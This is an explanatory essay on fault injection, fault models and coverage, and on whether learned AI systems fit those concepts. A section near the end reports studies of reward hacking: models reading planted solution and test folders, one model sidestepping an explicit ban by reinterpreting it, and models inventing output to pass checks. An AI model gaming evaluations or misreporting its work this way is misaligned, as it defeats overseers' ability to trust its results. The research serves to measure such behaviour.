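# Whether failures of learned AI systems can be described by a fault model

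## What does fault injection measure, and why does it need a fault model?

Fault injection tests a system by breaking part of it on purpose and watching what happens. Engineers use it on computers that control trains, aircraft and nuclear plants, where some part will eventually fail and the whole system must stay safe when it does. They may force a wire to the wrong voltage, flip a bit in memory or cut a network link, and check whether the protective mechanisms respond. The usual result is coverage, the share of injected faults that the system detects or handles safely.

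Every fault injection test relies on a fault model, a simplified list of the faults that engineers assume are possible, precise enough for them to analyse or inject those faults systematically. Designers of electronic circuits have used such lists for decades, but it is much less clear whether anyone can write one for an AI system that learned its behaviour from data. These systems often fail because nobody anticipated the input or the goal, even though every part computes exactly what training made it compute. To judge whether fault injection can help with learned systems, we need to know what it measures in the systems engineers developed it for.

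### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is a standard reference for the distinction. A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

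A medical pump might store the dose in memory as a binary number, with a broken memory cell that always reads 0 where it should be able to represent 8. A dose of 5 needs only the cells worth 4 and 1, so it is stored correctly and the fault stays dormant. A dose of 12 needs the cells worth 8 and 4, so the pump stores 4 instead, which is an error. If the program overwrites the number before using it, the error disappears without affecting the patient. If the number reaches the motor, the patient gets a third of the intended dose, which is a failure. The failure of a component is also a fault in the larger system that contains it.

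*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows another standard, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, so error comes before fault. The order from fault to error to failure suits fault injection better, because the tester introduces the fault and observes any resulting error or failure.

Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is for, so a system can comply with its written specification and still fail. In that case the fault lies in the specification, and people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault just as broadly, as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. They identify 31 likely combinations of fault characteristics, which include cosmic rays, design mistakes, wrong settings and sabotage. Under this definition, almost any failure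 has a fault behind it. A fault model has to list the possible faults beforehand, in a form that a tester can inject, which is much harder.

### Random and systematic faults

Safety engineers divide faults by how they arise. The division comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, which applies it to failures. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* reproduces the standard's definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation of the hardware. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the standard's publisher, describes a systematic failure in its 2014 entry as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can eliminate.

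A worn capacitor is a random hardware fault. It affects one unit, and replacing the capacitor fixes it. A program that miscounts the days in a leap year has a systematic fault. Reinstalling the program doesn't fix it, because every copy has the same fault and will miscount the days in every leap year.

The two also differ in how well past failures predict future ones. If 5 capacitors wear out in 1,000 units over a year, an engineer can use that rate to forecast the next year's failures. The leap-year fault may produce no failures for almost four years and then 1,000 on the same morning. According to a note in IEC 61508, quoted in a mailing-list discussion titled *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can quantify the rates of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but not those of systematic failures, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them.

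This difference also matters for backup equipment. Two identical computers protect against a worn part, assuming hardware breaks independently in each, but not against a repeatable mistake in the program they both run. Avižienis and colleagues point out that protecting against such a mistake requires the two computers to have separate designs. Khlaaf classes all software failures as systematic and concludes that methods designed for random failures do not uncover the design problems behind software failures. Testers still inject faults into ordinary programs, for instance by altering lines of code.

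### The stuck-at model

The classic fault model comes from digital circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates joined by lines, and each line carries a 0 or a 1. Real circuits break in many physical ways. A wire can crack, a transistor can short, or a speck of metal can bridge two tracks. The stuck-at model represents all of these as a line that stays permanently at 0 or 1, whatever value the circuit tries to put on it. If the engineer also assumes that only one line is faulty at a time, a circuit with n lines has 2n possible faults.

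An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, has three lines. Each line can be stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, so there are six possible single faults. Given inputs of 1 and 1, a healthy gate outputs 1 and a gate with any line stuck at 0 outputs 0, so this test exposes three of the six. Inputs of 0 and 1 expose a first input stuck at 1 and an output stuck at 1. Inputs of 1 and 0 expose the remaining fault, a second input stuck at 1. Anyone can check that these three tests cover all six faults.

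Assuming that only one line is faulty at a time keeps the number of possible faults small. If several lines can be faulty together, each line can be healthy, stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, so the lecture notes *Fault model* give the number of multiple faults for n lines as 3ⁿ − 1, which excludes the case where every line is healthy. Ten lines have 20 single faults and 59,048 multiple ones. The university course page *Basic test concepts* says that a good fault model must be simple enough to generate tests efficiently, and representative enough that very few defective parts pass a test that detects every fault in the model.

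Sources disagree about how far the stuck-at model has the second quality. According to the lecture notes, tests derived from it remain valid for most physical defects, including some that the model describes badly. Benso and Di Carlo (2011), in *The Art of Fault Injection*, are more sceptical and cite work in which stuck-at faults failed to represent the majority of real defects in chips. The two positions are partly compatible, since a test can expose a defect it was not designed for. But the evidence that the model works then comes from experience with real defective chips, which engineers can collect and examine, rather than from the neatness of its list of faults.

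### How a campaign runs

Ordinary testing does not reveal how a system behaves once something in it has broken. A control computer with a useless backup works normally until the main unit fails. Benso and Di Carlo treat this as the basic difference between dependability and performance. Engineers can measure speed with a benchmark program, but to evaluate dependability they have to observe the system after something has gone wrong, and a good system may run for years before anything does. Fault injection avoids this wait by introducing faults deliberately.

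*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes a fault injection campaign by four sets: the faults to inject, the activations (the work the system does meanwhile), the readouts (what the testers record) and the measures they compute at the end. The paper's own campaign tested a four-node prototype of Delta-4, a European design for a fault-tolerant computer network. Each node had a network controller meant to disconnect the node if the controller's own hardware went wrong.

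The first step was to choose the faults. The team forced pins on 86 chips of one controller to 0 or 1, up to three pins at a time. Most of the faults were intermittent, because the team judged these the most likely in service, and some were brief or permanent. The second step was to keep the network busy, because a fault in an idle circuit may never produce an error. The nodes exchanged two types of message traffic at varying intensity.

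Current sensors on the injection devices detected whether each fault had produced an error, which happened in 93% of the experiments in one typical set. The testers also recorded whether the faulty node disconnected itself and whether the other three kept working correctly. After each experiment, the equipment reset the network and started the next one. The campaign included almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, which amounts to about ten weeks of continuous running.

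The last step was to compute the measures. The network tolerated 85% of the faults with the first version of the hardware and software, and 90% with revised software. In the remaining cases, one or more healthy nodes dropped out along with the faulty one. A controller with duplicated circuits raised the figure to 99.55%, with 18 faults not tolerated in 4,019 significant experiments. From the first version to this one, the share of faults not tolerated fell from about 150 in 1,000 to fewer than 5.

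Coverage figures are also used in larger calculations. Arlat and colleagues combined their coverage figures with assumed rates of breakdown and estimated that the best version of the network would run 500 to 2,000 times as long as a single node before its first failure. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, has published research on using fault injection to obtain coverage figures for risk assessments of digital control systems in nuclear plants.

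### What the coverage figure means

Suppose a campaign injects 1,000 faults and the system handles 970 of them. The abstract of *A variance-reduction technique via fault-expansion for fault-coverage estimation* describes the usual procedure, which is to score each injection 1 or 0 and derive an estimate with a confidence interval. The estimate here is 970/1,000 = 0.97. Its standard error is the square root of 0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000, or about 0.0054, so the 95% interval, roughly two standard errors either way, is about 0.96 to 0.98.

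The sample behind that interval is smaller than it looks if some of the faults had no effect. Benso and Di Carlo give the example of a program with two blocks of code, only one of which runs during the test. About half of the randomly placed faults land in the idle block and do nothing. If 500 of the 1,000 faults were of this sort, the system handled 470 of the other 500, so its coverage of faults that produced errors was 0.94. Both coverage figures are correct, but they are based on different sets of faults, so whoever reports one has to state which faults are included and what work the system was doing.

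Demonstrating very high coverage also takes many injections. Even if the system handles every injected fault, it takes about 30,000 injections to show with 95% confidence that coverage exceeds 0.9999.

More injections cannot repair a fault model that leaves things out. Let p be the share of real faults that belong to the kinds on the list. True coverage is then

C = p × C(inside) + (1 − p) × C(outside),

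where the two terms in C on the right are the coverage of faults inside and outside the model. The campaign estimates only C(inside). If half of all real faults lie outside the model and the system handles none of those, true coverage is 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.485. Injecting 100,000 faults instead of 1,000 would shrink the interval around 0.97 to about a tenth of a percentage point on either side, and true coverage would still be 0.485. If the system happened to handle all of the unlisted faults, true coverage would be 0.985. Nothing in the test results distinguishes these cases, and p does not come from the test either. It has to come from knowledge of how such systems break in use.

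Avižienis and colleagues call this shortfall a lack of "fault assumption coverage" and distinguish it from weaknesses in the protective mechanisms. The underlying concern is usually called representativeness, which Arlat and Crouzet (2003) define as the plausibility of the fault model with respect to actual faults. They recommend judging it by consequences, so an injected fault is a fair substitute for a real one if the two cause similar errors, even when their physical causes differ.

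Almost all injection tools offer the flipped memory bit as their main fault. Benso and Di Carlo acknowledge that radiation does flip bits, but observe that the model is also popular because it is the easiest to inject. They advise working out the size of the fault space, which is the number of fault types times the number of locations times the number of moments at which a fault could occur. For bit flips in one megabyte of memory over a million clock cycles, the total is about eight trillion. Nobody injects that many faults, but a tester who knows the total can draw a proper sample and state what it represents.

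A stated list of faults also matters before testing begins. In slides on fault-tolerant design, Kopetz (2004) argues that without a precise fault hypothesis, a statement of the faults the system must tolerate, designers do not know which faults to design against and certifiers do not know what to check. Kopetz also wants a separate strategy for cases where the hypothesis does not hold.

### Learned components

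A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. The most common kind is the neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs the calculation on many examples, scores the outputs, and changes the parameters slightly to improve the score. The developers choose the examples, the scoring rule and the form of the calculation, but nobody sets the individual parameters by hand. When the finished network is used, which is called inference, the parameters normally stay fixed and the computer calculates an output from a new input. The computer can do all of this arithmetic correctly and still produce a wrong answer, such as "road sign" for a cyclist. The search for a fault model has nevertheless reached AI standards, including ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on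 functional safety that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2024).

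## Why is a learned system said to have no fault model?

When a learned system gives a wrong answer, engineers often find nothing broken in it. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, defines an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) likewise observes that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. If a system can fail without anything breaking, it is not obvious what faults a tester should inject.

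The argument that learned systems have no fault model rests on five claims:

1. A fault is a departure of some part from its intended design.
2. A learned system computes its wrong outputs with the same parameters and the same arithmetic as its right ones.
3. No complete specification of the right outputs exists apart from the training data.
4. The network has no parts with assigned functions that a tester could break one at a time.
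5. The cause of a failure lies partly in the input or the goal.

The claims may show that no list of broken parts covers the failures that matter. They give much weaker support to the stronger conclusion that no fault model of a learned system is possible, because several of them are only partly true.

### A detector that fails with nothing broken

Consider an invented detector that decides when a car should brake. Other software gives it two scores between 0 and 1 for each object ahead: a for how much the object is shaped like a person, and m for how much it moves like one. The detector computes

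2a + m − 2.5

and brakes if the result is positive. Training produced the three parameters (2, 1 and −2.5) from street scenes that included almost no bicycles.

A pedestrian with a = 0.9 and m = 0.9 scores 1.8 + 0.9 − 2.5 = 0.2, so the car brakes. A person pushing a bicycle moves like any other pedestrian, so m is still 0.9, but the bicycle obscures the outline of the body and lowers a to 0.5. The score is 1.0 + 0.9 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the car drives on.

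A tester could try injecting faults in the style of the stuck-at model, by forcing each parameter to 0 in turn.

| Detector | Pedestrian (0.9, 0.9) | Person pushing a bicycle (0.5, 0.9) | Drifting plastic bag (0.1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.2, brakes | −0.6, does not brake | −2.0, does not brake |
| Shape weight 2 set to 0 | −1.6, does not brake | −1.6, does not brake | −2.2, does not brake |
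| Motion weight 1 set to 0 | −0.7, does not brake | −1.5, does not brake | −2.3, does not brake |
| Constant −2.5 set to 0 | 2.7, brakes | 1.9, brakes | 0.5, brakes |

None of these faults explains the miss, because none makes the detector brake for the pedestrian but not for the person with the bicycle. If either weight is 0, the score can never be positive, so the car brakes for nobody, and one test with an ordinary pedestrian would expose the fault. If the constant is 0, the car brakes for both people and also for the plastic bag.

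Suppose the engineers add a checksum, a number calculated from the stored parameters that changes if any of them changes. It detects all three faults, so its coverage is 100%. It doesn't detect the failure involving the person with the bicycle, because no parameter has changed.

Nothing in the detector identifies one of the three parameters as the defective one. Raising the shape weight to 3.3, raising the motion weight to 1.7, or changing the constant to −1.8 would each make the car brake for the person with the bicycle. A repair can also cause new mistakes. With the constant at −1.8, a bus-shelter poster with a life-size photograph of a person (0.95, 0) scores 0.1 instead of −0.6, so the car brakes for it.

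### Is every fault a broken part?

A wire stuck at 0 is a fault in the sense that a part has departed from its design. The definition from Avižienis and colleagues is broader, and also covers gaps in the specification and even faults that result from deliberate design trade-offs. By this definition, the braking detector does have a fault: its developers left bicycles out of the training scenes.

Researchers have listed such faults. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the functional safety standard for road vehicles, mention faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm and the training set. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) uses a similarly broad definition that covers flawed algorithms, poor model design and bad data. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) based their *Taxonomy of Real Faults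 in Deep Learning Systems* partly on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners, then surveyed 21 other developers. For 13 of the 15 categories, at least half of the developers surveyed had met a fault of that kind.

These lists count against the strong conclusion, but they are not yet fault models, because a tester also needs a way to introduce each fault and a rough idea of how often it causes failures in use. The survey of developers shows that the faults are common in their work, but it does not show what share of wrong outputs each one explains. A tester also cannot infer a fault from a wrong output alone. According to *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a misclassification does not necessarily imply a bug, since no deep neural network can guarantee complete accuracy.

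### The same arithmetic and no separate specification

A learned system normally computes its right and wrong answers in the same way. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system whose learned detector is deterministic and keeps no memory of earlier images, so a given image always gets the same response. The analysis nevertheless treats each missed object as a random failure with a constant probability, where the randomness comes from the images the detector encounters on the road. Physical damage is the exception, since a fault in one especially influential parameter can reduce a model's output to nonsense, according to *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026).

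A system can still be faulty when it runs the same arithmetic for its correct and incorrect outputs. A program that miscounts the days in leap years uses the same code for every other year, and engineers call that code faulty because it contradicts the calendar. They have no comparable standard for checking the parameters of a learned detector.

Salay and colleagues attribute this difficulty to using training data in place of a specification. A training set is necessarily incomplete, and the trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to that set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. They also discuss the possibility that nobody could write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian, because people learn such categories partly from examples. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, agrees that listing the correct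 output for every input is feasible only in the most trivial applications.

Burton's alternative is to constrain the outputs. For every input i, the requirement is

if A(i), then G(i, M(i)),

where M(i) is the system's output, A is a set of assumptions about the conditions of use, and G is a guarantee that the output must satisfy. For the braking detector, A might be that a person is within 40 metres in daylight, and G that the car brakes. The miss of the person with the bicycle clearly violates this requirement. People can therefore recognise a failure without a complete specification. What they cannot do is check the parameters one by one, because the requirement applies to the output of the whole system and fixes no value for any parameter.

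### Parts without assigned functions

Engineers usually know what each line in a circuit is for. Khlaaf points out that hardware safety methods depend on this knowledge and on measured failure rates for each kind of part. Neither is available for a neural network. Salay and colleagues consider networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. They argue that even if researchers can identify units with distinct functions in such a network, this structure emerged during training and may change arbitrarily when developers retrain the network on slightly different data. A list of parts made for one version may therefore not apply to the next.

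Salay and colleagues still count fault injection among the techniques that carry over to neural networks, because a tester can break links or change weights at random. However, the tester doesn't know beforehand what each broken link was supposed to do.

Understanding the parts better would help less than one might expect. The invented braking detector has only three parameters, and their roles are clear, since one weighs shape, one weighs motion and one sets the threshold. A list of the ways those parameters can break would still not include the detector's failure. Engineers who understood the inside of a network might be able to explain why it missed someone, and perhaps predict whom it will miss next, but it would still miss people with every part intact.

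### Inputs that nobody anticipated

The input was part of the cause in the bicycle case, but this is also true of many ordinary faults. The broken memory cell in the medical pump did nothing until someone entered a dose that needed it. Avižienis and colleagues call such an input an activation pattern. Burton applies the same scheme to learned systems, where limitations in the training data or the model leave an insufficiency that certain inputs, called triggering conditions, turn into a wrong output. So an external cause does not rule out an internal one. The practical difficulty is listing the inputs, because a tester can count the possible bit flips in a megabyte of memory but not the things that might appear in front of a car.

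A common problem is distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ statistically from the training data. For example, a detector trained in summer may be used in snow. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. The report adds that this coverage is hard to define, because camera images contain so many pixels that every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. Developers also often use data collected for another purpose, which adds to the difficulty.

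An input's difference from the training data is also a poor substitute for a list of faults. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models sometimes succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. The paper studies a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It divides the sources of the system's failures into development faults, physical faults and interaction faults, which come from outside during use. An image from outside the system's design conditions is easy to classify as an interaction fault, but it is much harder to find an ordinary-looking image that will trigger a development fault. The paper concludes that most faults do not correspond directly to particular inputs.

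Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. In an example from the National Academies, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, correctly labels a photograph of a school bus, but labels it an ostrich after a change too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes such mistakes to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that help to predict the right label but that people can't interpret and tiny changes can disrupt. These patterns exist in standard datasets, so a network that uses them is doing what training rewards, even when the result looks like a malfunction.

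*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that these features are more than noise from one training set, since they remain useful for labelling new natural images. A repair that removed them would therefore also remove a source of right answers. The explanation is not settled. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. That would put more of the cause inside the network, though it would still be a result of normal training rather than of a broken part.

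### Goals that nobody intended

A system can also fail on ordinary inputs because it pursues the wrong goal. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its parameters to earn more. Developers choose the reward to represent what they want, but a program can earn a high reward without doing what they want.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that developers or users did not intend but that scores highly on the evaluation. Many researchers call this reward hacking. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that loses points for driving too close to others and learns to exploit weaknesses in its sensors so that they no longer register the distance. They think this failure can be traced to a fault in the reward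 function, which is another reason to doubt the strong conclusion.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) defines it as a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The paper's best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

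Nothing in the training levels distinguished "get the coin" from "go to the end". Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in it. This makes the lack of variety in the original training set a plausible candidate for the fault. But nobody could see that the set had too little variety until someone thought of moving the coin.

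Reward hacking is common in recent AI models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model had to complete a series of tasks from text files, one of which was empty, and an automatic check accepted any answer in the right format. Some models invented a summary of an article that did not exist. Every leading model tested exploited the evaluation at least some of the time in most of the settings.

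The same team also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%. Part of that increase may reflect greater ability rather than a greater inclination to cheat, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress in the more complicated settings to have the chance.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) used a more direct method in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. In each of 89 programming and command-line tasks, they placed a folder with the solution and the grading tests where the model could find it, and used software to record every access. The table gives the share of completed runs in which each model used the folder.

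| Model | No warning | Warned to avoid any shortcut | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Some of the cases counted without a warning are fairly innocent. In one run, Claude Opus 5 disclosed in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The cases counted after a warning are harder to excuse. In one run, GLM-5.2 got around the explicit ban by reasoning, after it had already run the scripts in the folder, that the instruction only prohibited reading them. Among the runs with a general warning, Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder tasks.

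Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found a similar pattern even when the answers were unavailable. Gui gave models 20 difficult repairs to large open-source programs, with the network blocked and later versions of the code removed. Nearly every model still searched for the finished repair, mostly on the hardest tasks, although Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it did not vary the training.

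Hacking rates differ greatly between tests. *SpecBench* (2026) reports hacking in roughly 70% to 84% of cases when three models wrote kernels (small programs for graphics processors), while the highest rate in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) was 13.9%. In all of this work, the researchers changed the task, the instructions or the training, and did not have to damage the model to make it cheat.

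### When fault injection becomes an accuracy test

A tester who cannot break a part that matters can only supply difficult inputs. Suppose a tester shows the braking detector 1,000 pictures of people pushing bicycles, and it brakes for 970 of them. The result, 0.97, is the detector's accuracy on such pictures, although it looks the same as a coverage figure from a campaign that injected 1,000 faults.

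In the Delta-4 campaign, the team introduced faults into a working network and measured how well it kept working. In the bicycle test, by contrast, the detector is in the same condition for all 1,000 pictures, and a better detector will score higher simply because it is better at recognising people.

Salay and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that faults in a learned component can only increase its error rate. Burton defines the measured failure rate as the proportion of inputs that violate the guarantee, among those that meet the assumptions. For the bicycle pictures, this is 30/1,000, or 0.03, which is just 1 minus the accuracy.

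Such a test is still worth running, but it has the usual limits of accuracy tests. Its result depends on the choice of pictures, and Burton notes that nobody can perfectly characterise the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. The National Academies also contrast the 5% error rate considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical systems may need. If each picture counted as one independent trial, demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence would require about three billion pictures without an error.

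This argument works for mistakes of recognition, which more capable systems make less often. It applies less easily to unwanted goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring them. If the scoring is biased, better predictions could make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. A more capable system can therefore do worse on a test for unwanted goals, though it would not do worse on a test of accuracy.

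Researchers have tried to measure the two separately. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports how often each model succeeds and how often it cheats. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, succeeded at 88.5% of tasks and had no recorded exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made their exploits easy to carry out, so that a weak model's low exploit rate would be less likely to come from a lack of skill.

The folder that Roth and colleagues planted comes closest to an injected fault. The testers know where it is and can detect every use of it automatically. But they placed it in the model's environment, not in the model, and it represents only two kinds of cheating, reading the solution and reading the tests. They acknowledge that their rates are a lower bound, because they count a model that cheats in any other way as honest.

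Four of the models also took two other tests of reward hacking. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by violating the written instructions, they cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four with the planted folder and least often on ImpossibleBench. A planted opportunity to cheat can thus measure something other than capability, but like a flipped bit, it is not necessarily representative, because a model's response to one opportunity poorly predicts its response to others.

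## Is a learned system really different from ordinary software?

Ordinary software also fails with every part intact. Programs don't wear out as hardware does, so any mistake in a program has been there since somebody wrote or changed it. Avižienis and colleagues class such mistakes as development faults, meaning faults introduced while building or modifying a system. On this view, the lack of bicycles in the braking detector's training scenes is a development fault, like a programmer's failure to handle leap years. Testers inject faults into ordinary programs, so a fault model for a network can't be ruled out just because nothing in the network has broken.

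Ordinary software can also have incomplete specifications. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant variables such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the requirement to mean values in the software, such as the valve setting. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add more catalyst, the program left the valve open, and the reactor overheated.

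Software that has learned nothing can also fail because of data that nobody checked properly. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Shaw's paraphrase of the company's initial analysis, CrowdStrike had validated its code in February and had only released new data.

### Which faults are new?

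Salay and colleagues considered this objection because ISO 26262 requires engineers to analyse how faults lead to harmful failures. They found that some of the neural-network faults in published catalogues are really conventional software faults. For example, if a neuron randomly changes its connections while the network is in use, the fault is in the software that runs the network. But faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set have no counterpart in a hand-written program. Salay and colleagues see this as an advantage, because developers could build tools to find such faults whatever task the network is learning.

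They find nothing new about the resulting failures, because every fault in a learned component leads to one failure mode, a wrong output for some input, and most software failures take the same form. They conclude that engineers can analyse a learned component's failures as they would a program's, and that the standard's existing recommendations apply.

"A wrong output for some input" fairly describes how a component looks from outside, but it is too broad to serve as a fault model. A circuit line stuck at 0 also leads to a wrong output for some input. The stuck-at model is useful because it predicts which inputs will produce wrong outputs and what those outputs will be. Knowing that the training set lacked bicycles lets us predict much less. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different network each time, even from the same training set, so one network might miss people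 with bicycles while another recognises most of them.

### Imitating programmers' mistakes

Early software fault injection borrowed its fault model from hardware. Testers flipped bits in a program's code and internal data, assuming that the resulting errors resembled those caused by programming mistakes. *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* (Natella, Winter and colleagues, 2018) reports that later experiments showed flipped bits imitate only the simplest mistakes, because many real mistakes span several statements.

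Researchers then examined hundreds of bug fixes from open-source projects, identified the most common mistakes, and built a technique called G-SWFIT that introduces similar mistakes into other programs. Suppose a fix to a medical pump's software adds a forgotten check that refuses any dose above a limit. A tester can imitate the original mistake by deleting a similar check from another pump's software, then enter an excessive dose to see whether some other safeguard, such as a separate flow limiter, stops the pump. Programmers make the same kind of change in mutation testing, but they do it to see whether their tests detect the mistake.

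*Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) surveys how software fault injection methods developed toward greater representativeness, efficiency and usability. Representativeness is the hardest to establish, because a program can be altered in countless ways and only some of them resemble mistakes that programmers make and fail to notice.

The choice of which mistakes to inject can greatly change the measured coverage. For example, a safeguard might restart a program when it crashes but never check its answers. If 80% of the injected mistakes cause crashes and the rest cause wrong answers, the safeguard's measured coverage is 0.8. But if only 30% of real mistakes cause crashes, its true coverage is 0.3.

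Evidence from real programs suggests that this risk is serious. Natella and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, Mozilla and the Apache web server. The largest group were semantic bugs, where the program does something other than what the requirements or the programmer intended, often because someone forgot a special case. Most of these bugs have effects beyond crashing the program, so a tool that only simulates crashes would miss their main effects.

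In their own experiment, Natella and colleagues injected more than 10,000 faults into components of 10 C and C++ programs. They compared the data that each faulty component passed to the rest of the program with the data from a fault-free run. The faults corrupted this data in 31.8% of all experiments, or 55.6% of those in which the fault was not dormant. These figures imply that about 43% of the injected faults were dormant and had no effect.

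The corrupted data rarely looked like the result of a flipped bit. Most wrong values differed only slightly from the right ones, and a single fault could corrupt several megabytes. The component often gave no warning. These results show that the older tools misrepresent even the effects of programming mistakes. However, the faults in the experiment were themselves artificial, and a list based on bug fixes can include only mistakes that somebody found.

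Software fault injection therefore partly supports the objection, since testers have workable fault models for design mistakes. But those models depend on repairs that show what was wrong. A programmer's fix usually changes a few identifiable lines. Retraining a network can change all of its parameters, so comparing them before and after would not normally show a tester what to copy into another network. A record of changes to the training data might be more useful, which is one reason researchers have tried injecting mistakes into training instead.

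### Random failures from software that never varies

Engineers often say that software has no failure rate, because a program either contains a mistake or it doesn't. But a program that responds to each input in exactly the same way can still fail at unpredictable times, because its inputs arrive unpredictably. Its probability of failure per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to respond, is

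P(failure) = sum of p(x) over every input x in F,

where F is the set of inputs on which the program fails and p(x) is the probability of input x in the operational profile.

*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) illustrates ordinary software with a function that returns the day after a given date. Suppose a programmer's version returns 1 March for 28 February in every year, including leap years, and is otherwise correct. The table shows how often it would fail for three users over four years, if each user's dates are equally likely.

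| User | Dates entered | Dates on which it fails | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Any date | 1 of 1,461 | 0.0007 |
| Winter festival | February dates only | 1 of 113 | 0.009 |
| Payroll office | The first of each month | 0 of 48 | 0 |

All three users have the same program with the same mistake. Its probability of failure differs because their operational profiles differ.

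The calculation works the same way for a learned component. If 1 in 500 pedestrians in front of a car is pushing a bicycle, and the braking detector misses all of these people and nobody else, its probability of failure per pedestrian is 0.002. In a city where 1 in 50 pedestrians is pushing a bicycle, the probability is 0.02. The detector always responds to a given picture in the same way, so a tester needs new pictures from the same profile to estimate this probability.

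Nobody knows the set F in advance for a real system, but testers can estimate the total without knowing it. If the probability of failure is q, the probability of getting through n independent demands without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, 10,000 independent demands with no failures give a 95% upper bound of about 3/10,000, or 0.0003, on the probability of failure per demand. If the true probability were higher, 10,000 successes in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

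The bound applies only to the profile that supplied the demands. The payroll office could run the date program 10,000 times, see no failures and correctly conclude that its own probability of failure is below 0.0003. The festival would be wrong to rely on that figure, because its true probability is about 30 times as high.

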